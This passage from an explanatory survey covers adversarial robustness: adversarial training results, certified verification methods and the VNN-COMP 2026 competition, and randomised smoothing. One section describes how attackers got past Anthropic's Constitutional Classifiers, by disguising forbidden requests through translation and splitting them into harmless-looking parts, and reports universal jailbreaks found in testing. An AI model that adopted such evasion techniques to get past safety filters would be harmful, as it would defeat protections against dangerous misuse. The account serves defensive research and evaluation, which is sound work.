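The first term of the TRADES loss rewards the correct label on the clean picture. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked pictures, whatever the label is. On a small network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

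Some of that lead came from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that, after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training pictures but raises it on attacked test pictures. This effect, now known as robust overfitting, is surprisingly small in ordinary deep networks. Keeping an earlier copy of the model remedies it, and for a model trained against Euclidean changes of up to 128/255, that alone cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the best methods of the time, including TRADES.

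Overfitting suggests that the model needs more training pictures, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Developers now make more with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect by training the same network for the same time on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. The network reached 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack with real pictures alone, 73.8% with nine generated pictures to every real one, and 73.6% with generated pictures alone. It was a vision transformer, which needs unusually large amounts of data, so the gain is probably smaller for other designs.

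### From 44% to 74%

The table gives some of the main steps on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

| Year | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic pictures | 88.7% | 66.1% |
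| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

AutoAttack lowered the scores of the PGD and TRADES models by about three points each. The gap between them barely changed, so the improvement of TRADES over PGD did not depend on a weak test.

The 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the list at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the same model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10%, below the original model's score. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for their largest transformer. That model is not on the list, and its robust accuracy was measured only with AutoAttack.

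To estimate how well people would do, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their model. On average, the three labeled nearly two thirds correctly. If people also got every picture right that the model did, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. That assumption favors people, and three researchers are a small sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network rather than people.

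The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model scores 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The invalid pictures therefore make the model seem further from perfect than it is, but it trails people by about 17 points with or without them.

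### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether larger versions of the same recipe would close the gap. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures and E the loss that remains however large both become. A, B and E also depend on the task, and the full version lets the last two terms vary with the quality of the synthetic pictures.

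The formula indicated that the previous leading model was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous leader. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The leading model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extends the curve almost a billionfold, based on a single family of networks. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem, but it is little guide to what a better algorithm could do.

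Other scaling studies had similar results. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that making adversarially trained models larger did not improve robustness proportionately. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used black-box attacks and found that ten times as much data reduced attack success by only 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%.

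### The price in accuracy and in coverage

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench lists. On average, the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list score 12.0 points lower than the best ordinary model. Part of that gap exists because some of the robust models use older or smaller networks. A fairer comparison, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, gives a gap of 7.6 points, or roughly two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. The same comparison gives a gap of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of CIFAR-10's ten.

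The most robust models have lost less accuracy than the average. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether anyone will attack the system. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that adversarial training may be most relevant for models with a security role.

The protection is also narrow. Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, trained at a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, held up well to that limit but failed abruptly just beyond it. Scionis and colleagues' rankings showed that changing the distance measure can weaken the protection similarly. Adversarial training can even create the opposite weakness, because a model that has learned to ignore small changes may ignore some that matter. Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* describes work by Jacobsen and colleagues,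 who found that completely different images can lead a network to the same answer and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this.

### Is some loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label in, say, 95% of cases, and many faint features, each only slightly correlated with the right label. Together, the faint features identify the label almost perfectly. The attacker cannot change an input enough to reverse the strong feature, but can make every faint feature correlate with the wrong label instead.

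Now take a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs.

1. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, and there the faint features disagree with it.
2. The classifier may be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of those disagreements.
3. An attacker takes an input whose strong feature is correct and reverses the faint ones. The result looks exactly like one of the disagreements.
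4. The classifier again sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, but now that is the right answer. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Relying on that feature alone lowers ordinary accuracy by four points but raises accuracy under attack by 76 points, and no training method can avoid this tradeoff.

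Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which the two classes alternate in stripes exactly ε wide. A perfect classifier then has a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack. But the attacker's change here moves the input into the other class, which a threat model is supposed to exclude.

Both proofs concern invented data, and the dispute is about whether photographs resemble that data. The human results suggest that photographs mostly don't. People could still recognise the object in about 93% of the attacked test pictures, so those pictures still contain the information needed to label them correctly. The loss of accuracy in practice may therefore come from having too few training examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) tests that idea with robust self-training.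 An ordinary model labels many unlabelled pictures, and a second model learns to reproduce those labels under attack while also learning from the original data. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

Wu and colleagues' mixing experiment is stronger evidence, because it varied only the source of the pictures. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4% as robust accuracy rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. But more data does not remove the trade-off, since even with 50 million generated pictures, a heavier TRADES penalty lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robustness.

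Andrew Ilyas, then a doctoral student at MIT, instead told Communications of the ACM that the loss of accuracy is not necessarily bad. Adversarial training stops a model from using faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not rely on. If the aim is a model that recognises things as people do, the lower score may be a better measure of its ability, but the developer still has a product that makes more mistakes.

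### Do robust models see more as people do?

If adversarial training makes models rely less on patterns that people ignore, it should have uses outside security. Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of robust models with respect to the pixels trace edges and shapes that people recognise, while those of ordinary models look like noise. Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that robust ImageNet models, though less accurate on ImageNet itself, were often better starting points than ordinary models for training on other image tasks. RobustBench lists both benefits among the reasons to study robustness to small changes.

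*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely robust classifiers match human vision. In earlier experiments on simpler pictures, when a robust and an ordinary model disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust model's label. The new study compared robust ImageNet classifiers with one another. A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until two classifiers confidently gave the same picture different labels, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

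Each of the four classifiers used in the search matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be about half, because the two classifiers in a pair gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them agreed with each person. But the narrow range shows that none of the four matched people consistently better than the others. Seventeen other robust models give a fairer measure, because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training therefore leaves a model well short of human judgement on pictures that are not small alterations of photographs.

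### Training on attacks in text and in Go

The same training loop can be applied to text, although text has no natural equivalent of a limit of 8/255 per pixel. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applied it to language models that classify messages as spam. In each round, the researchers attacked some training messages with GCG, a gradient-guided search over pieces of text, then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with a loss of no more than two percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Larger models reached it with less adversarial training compute relative to their original training compute. When the researchers trained on random insertions instead of GCG attacks, no model reached the target. As with one-step attacks on images, training against a weak attack produced models that appeared robust but were not.

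Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won even though Go seems to offer better conditions for robustness, since the best programs play far above human level, attackers can make only legal moves, and nobody can dispute who won. The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect until it is too late. The attacking program otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs can beat it.

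In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added hand-made positions with such rings to its training. For the other two, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in repeated rounds, and built a Go program on a vision transformer. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to handle the examples they were shown but not the general principle about rings, which a human player picks up from a few games.

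Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) uses generated attacks to train separate filters and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The method starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing what the model may help with and what it may not, such as chemical weapons. A language model writes both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and disguises many of them with translations and known tricks for getting round safety rules. One classifier learns to screen what users write, and another checks the answer as the model produces it. Unlike PGD training, this method does not search for worst-case attacks during training, so how well the filters work depends on how varied the generated attacks are.

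On 10,000 generated attack prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People had also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the percentages above come from a newer, cheaper version, so the 3,000 hours of testing do not show that the newer version is robust. In a public test of that version, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

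The January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth of the computing needed to run the larger classifier on everything and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The company bases its claim of strong protection on 1,700 hours of attacks by people, who could adapt to the filters as they worked, whereas a fixed set of generated prompts stays the same.

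## Proving robustness by computing bounds on a network

A failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. Formal verification can settle the question for a stated set of inputs. A verification program, or verifier, takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It tries to prove that no allowed input gives a forbidden output, or to find a counterexample. For adversarial robustness, the allowed inputs are those within ε of a given picture, and an output is forbidden if some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

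A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the network labels an input "cat" when y is above zero. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, so y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the label is "cat". If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1, both ReLUs still receive positive numbers, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.4, y is at least 0.8 and the label stays "cat".

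This was easy because neither ReLU could become inactive. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function whose minimum is easy to find. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

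Goodfellow and Papernot trace network verification to a system that Pulina and colleagues published in 2010, before anyone had described adversarial examples in deep networks. The system handled networks with a single hidden layer of fewer than a dozen units. Adversarial attacks gave researchers a reason to verify much larger networks and a specific property to prove. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) cites the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues as evidence that safety-critical networks need formal guarantees.

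They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because avionics hardware has little memory. The developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Earlier work towards aviation approval had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

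Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for problems with linear equations and limits. It searches for a counterexample as follows.

1. Represent each ReLU by two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out, and allow them to disagree at first.
2. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
3. Find a ReLU whose two variables disagree and change one to match the other. If that breaks a limit elsewhere, return to step 2.
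4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
5. Stop with a counterexample when everything agrees, or with a proof when every case has led to a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the state of all the others. They checked ten properties. Seven appear in the table, and they also proved the other three, each on one network.

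| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
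| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total. The counterexample in the last row was an input where the network's output was inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

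The 35 refutations in the second row did not lead to a repair, because the fault was in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and on reflection this behaviour was acceptable.

Engineers can usually state exactly what ordinary software must never do, such as cause a memory error, and then try to prove that it never does. Learned behaviour is often impossible to specify this way. Nobody can define a picture of a cat in terms of pixels, for example, so verifiers prove a substitute property, such as that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 8/255.

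Katz and colleagues also proved robustness in this narrower sense, for one of the networks at five arbitrary inputs. Around three of the inputs, the advice stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm. Around the other two, it stayed the same for every change of up to 0.025, but not for every change of up to 0.05. Larger distances took much longer to verify. For one input, the proof took six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but managed this only for small networks.

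### Interval bounds

A cheaper approach gives up the exact answer and computes a range that is certain to contain it. Interval arithmetic does this by carrying a lowest and a highest possible value through the network. In the example with a budget of 0.1:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
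3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The output y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

The lower bound of 0.6 is above zero, which proves the label is safe. It is lower than the true minimum of 0.8 because step 4 combines the lowest sum with the highest difference. The lowest sum requires x₁ = 0.9 and the highest difference requires x₁ = 1.1, and no single input has both values.

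With a budget of 0.6, the sum lies between 0.3 and 2.7 and the difference between −0.7 and 1.7. The second ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.7, and the interval lower bound on y is 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4. A bound below zero doesn't prove that the label stays the same, but it doesn't show that an attack exists either, because the true minimum might still be above zero. In a deep network, the gap between the computed bounds and the true range usually grows from layer to layer.

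### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs by bounding each hidden unit above and below with a linear function instead of a single number. With a budget of 0.1, both ReLUs in the example are certain to be active, so the linear bound is y = 2x₂, which gives the exact minimum, 0.8.

With a budget of 0.6, the second ReLU may be active or inactive. Over the range from −0.7 to 1.7, its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies on or above it everywhere, which gives

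h₂ ≤ (1.7/2.4) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.7).

The first ReLU is always active, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the upper bound on h₂ gives, with rounded coefficients,

y ≥ 0.29x₁ + 1.71x₂ − 0.50.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.1, where it is about −0.55. The table compares the bounds at three budgets.

| Budget | Interval bound on y | Linear bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
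| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 |

The label holds for every perturbation budget below 0.5, but interval bounds prove this only for budgets below 0.25, and linear bounds only for budgets below about 0.42. At a budget of 0.3, for example, only the linear bound proves that the label is safe. A robustness figure computed from bounds therefore depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network.

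*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tightens such bounds. For a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The program uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes, much as an attacker uses it to choose pixel changes.

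### Branch and bound

A verifier can raise the lower bound from −0.55 to the true minimum of −0.2 by splitting the inputs into two groups according to the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is active, so y = 2x₂. This is at least −0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is inactive, so y = x₁ + x₂. This is at least 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Every allowed input belongs to one of the groups, so y is never below −0.2. The network reaches that value at (1, −0.1), where h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.1. This input is a counterexample to the claim that the label is always "cat". The split does prove the weaker claim that y stays above −0.5, which the linear bound alone narrowly failed to prove.

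Splitting helps here because each group has its own exact linear formula. Interval arithmetic would still subtract 1.7 from 0.3 in the first group and get −1.4. In the second group, the bound of 0.3 is too low, since x₂ > x₁ ≥ 0.4 means y is above 0.8. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using each split's condition when computing the bounds.

On a larger network, branch and bound repeats these steps.

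1. Compute a bound for the whole set of inputs, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU of uncertain state and split the set in two.
3. Compute a bound for each part and discard any part that is now proved safe.
4. Continue with the remaining parts until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Verifiers often run an attack first, since a counterexample makes the rest of the work unnecessary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, runs PGD, tries linear bounds if the attack fails, and never splits the problem into smaller ones. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Attack research thus provides a component of verifiers as well as a reason to build them, but most of the difficulty lies in the proofs.

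### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Adversarial training uses an attack to search for the worst input, but the attack may miss it and so underestimate the worst-case loss. Training for provable bounds instead uses an upper bound on that loss.

1. Carry the interval of allowed inputs through the network to get a range for each class's score.
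2. Assume the worst combination: the lowest score for the right class and the highest for every other class.
3. Compute the loss for those scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Such training favours networks whose interval bounds are tight. The small network's bound was too low because x₁ cancels out, which interval arithmetic does not account for. A network that computes 2 · ReLU(x₂) gives the same output as the small network for every input within 0.1 of (1, 0.5), but its interval bound is exactly 0.8, the true minimum. Favouring tight bounds restricts what a network can compute, which probably explains part of the loss of accuracy.

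That drawback is large. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, and the table shows the four for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that no change within the perturbation budget alters the label.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
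|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 8/255, the PGD-trained model of 2018 classified 87.1% of clean images correctly, about 30 percentage points more than these networks. Its robust accuracy of 44.0% was also higher than their certified accuracy, but a better attack could lower it, while a sound certified figure holds against every attack within the budget. The best adversarially trained model now has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Nobody knows how much of the gap between that figure and the certified 35.5% a better attack would remove, and how much reflects a real loss of robustness from certified training.

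Certified accuracy can be lower than true robust accuracy because it counts every picture on which the verifier ran out of time as a failure. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network. But if every undecided picture were counted as a success, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's would be 72.6%. A better verifier might therefore rank the wide network higher.

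### The 2026 competition

Verification researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition, where the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The organisers then scale the scores in each set so that the best tool gets 100 points, which gives a set of 12 problems the same weight as one of 1,080.

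Thirteen tools took part. The table gives the first five.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

On one set of problems, penalties for 86 wrong answers reduced NeuralSAT's score from 9,630 points to −3,270, which counted as zero. Without those penalties, it would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT. The year before, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked NeuralSAT second of seven tools. α,β-CROWN was first that year too. Two developers built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers and scored within 3% of the winner.

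Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winning tool solved many of them in about two seconds each.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of all the problems in the main track. Nearly a third of these were small sentence classifiers, on which it solved every problem. Without them, its share is 91%. But some organisers of problem sets had deliberately removed easy cases, so neither figure says how often verification would succeed on a typical network. A solved problem may also be a refutation, as more than a third of the winner's were.

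The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Problems | Weights in each network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a known state. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the attacker may change every pixel by 1/255. Of the 209 problems the winner failed to solve, 199 came from six sets of image classifiers. Those 199 include 22 of the 60 problems built from networks trained for provable bounds, so even such training does not guarantee that a proof will finish in time. Randomised smoothing, which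 classifies many noisy copies of an input, avoids these difficulties because it does not analyse the network's internals.

The sentence classifiers show how far these methods are from verifying a language model. A large model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier checks only this small network. For each original sentence, the allowed inputs form a box around the lists for various rewordings that keep its meaning. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted 662. A proof covers only rewordings whose lists fall inside the box, and a counterexample may be a list that no real sentence produces.

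### Correct answers without proofs

The competition rewards correct answers, even if the tool hasn't proved them. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score on average if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox, one of the lower-ranked tools, looks for counterexamples by sampling and optimisation and may report a property as true when it finds none. Its developer acknowledges that such results are not sound proofs, but the tool still earned full marks on two sets of problems.

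The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they usually detect a false "proved" only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT answered "proved" for all 200 problems, while no other tool exceeded α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but a program that always answered "proved" would have scored the same. The set's designers had removed every problem for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

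Two other sets address this weakness. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. The winner gave only one wrong answer, on the set with hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. This would let people verify a robustness claim without trusting the verifier.

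### Rounding error

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. A verifier may compute a bound slightly above zero when the exact bound is slightly below it. The network may also give different results on different machines, because adding the same numbers in another order changes the rounding.

Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a sound proof. Exact arithmetic would guarantee one, but it is usually at least ten times slower. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

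Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, which could make a true claim look false. In the example network with a budget of 0.5, the lowest possible y is exactly 0, so the claim that y is never negative is true. If the judge lets inputs exceed the budget by 0.0001, the input (1, −0.0001) is allowed and gives y = −0.0002. One tool could then correctly prove the claim while another "refuted" it, and both could earn points.

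In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. They ran each one through a fixed version of the software and checked the output. If the output was forbidden without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had claimed a proof lost 150 points. If the output was within 0.0001 of being forbidden, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its 10 points, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalised. Two opposite answers can therefore both score when an output lies very close to the limit. The organisers call the rule a compromise because their reference run also rounds.

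Rounding is unlikely to matter when the bound is well above zero, unless someone has designed the network to exploit it. But a proof about real numbers does not by itself cover the program that runs in an aircraft or a car, because that program rounds its calculations.

### How hard verification is in the worst case

No known verifier is fast on every ReLU network, and Katz and colleagues showed why one would be hard to build. They proved that verification is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. You can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they translated 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a network.

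A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition on statements q₁, q₂ and q₃:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The value c is 1 if any of the statements is true and 0 if none is. The values for all n conditions add up to n exactly when the choice satisfies the whole formula, and a few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. No one knows whether a fast method exists, which is the P versus NP question. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not prevent verifiers from doing well on the networks people build.

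Until recently, theorists could support a stronger statement using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. The translation into a network needs only about one ReLU per condition and a few per variable, so the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time also grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

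In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. Lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported, although the problems may still be just as hard. The proof that verification is NP-complete doesn't depend on the hypothesis and is still valid.

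The algorithm does not directly provide a faster verifier. Translating a network with ordinary weights into 3-SAT adds many variables for the digits of each number, and these could cancel any gain. Szeider also calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, when the algorithm starts to do better than trying every combination. Even the version with the best theoretical bound tries every combination on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

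## Certificates from random noise, and what any certificate leaves out

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it works on models of any size and design, unlike verifiers that compute bounds. Lecuyer and colleagues first used it to certify an ImageNet classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius the method can guarantee.

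The method builds a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from an existing one. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original gives most often when random noise is added to the picture. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues compute it for a single picture as follows.

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1).
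2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
4. From that count, compute a number p such that the true probability of the candidate label is at least p, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above 1/2, return the label with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change with a Euclidean length below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's label, however the attacker finds it. Because the procedure relies on sampling, it has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

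### Why the radius follows

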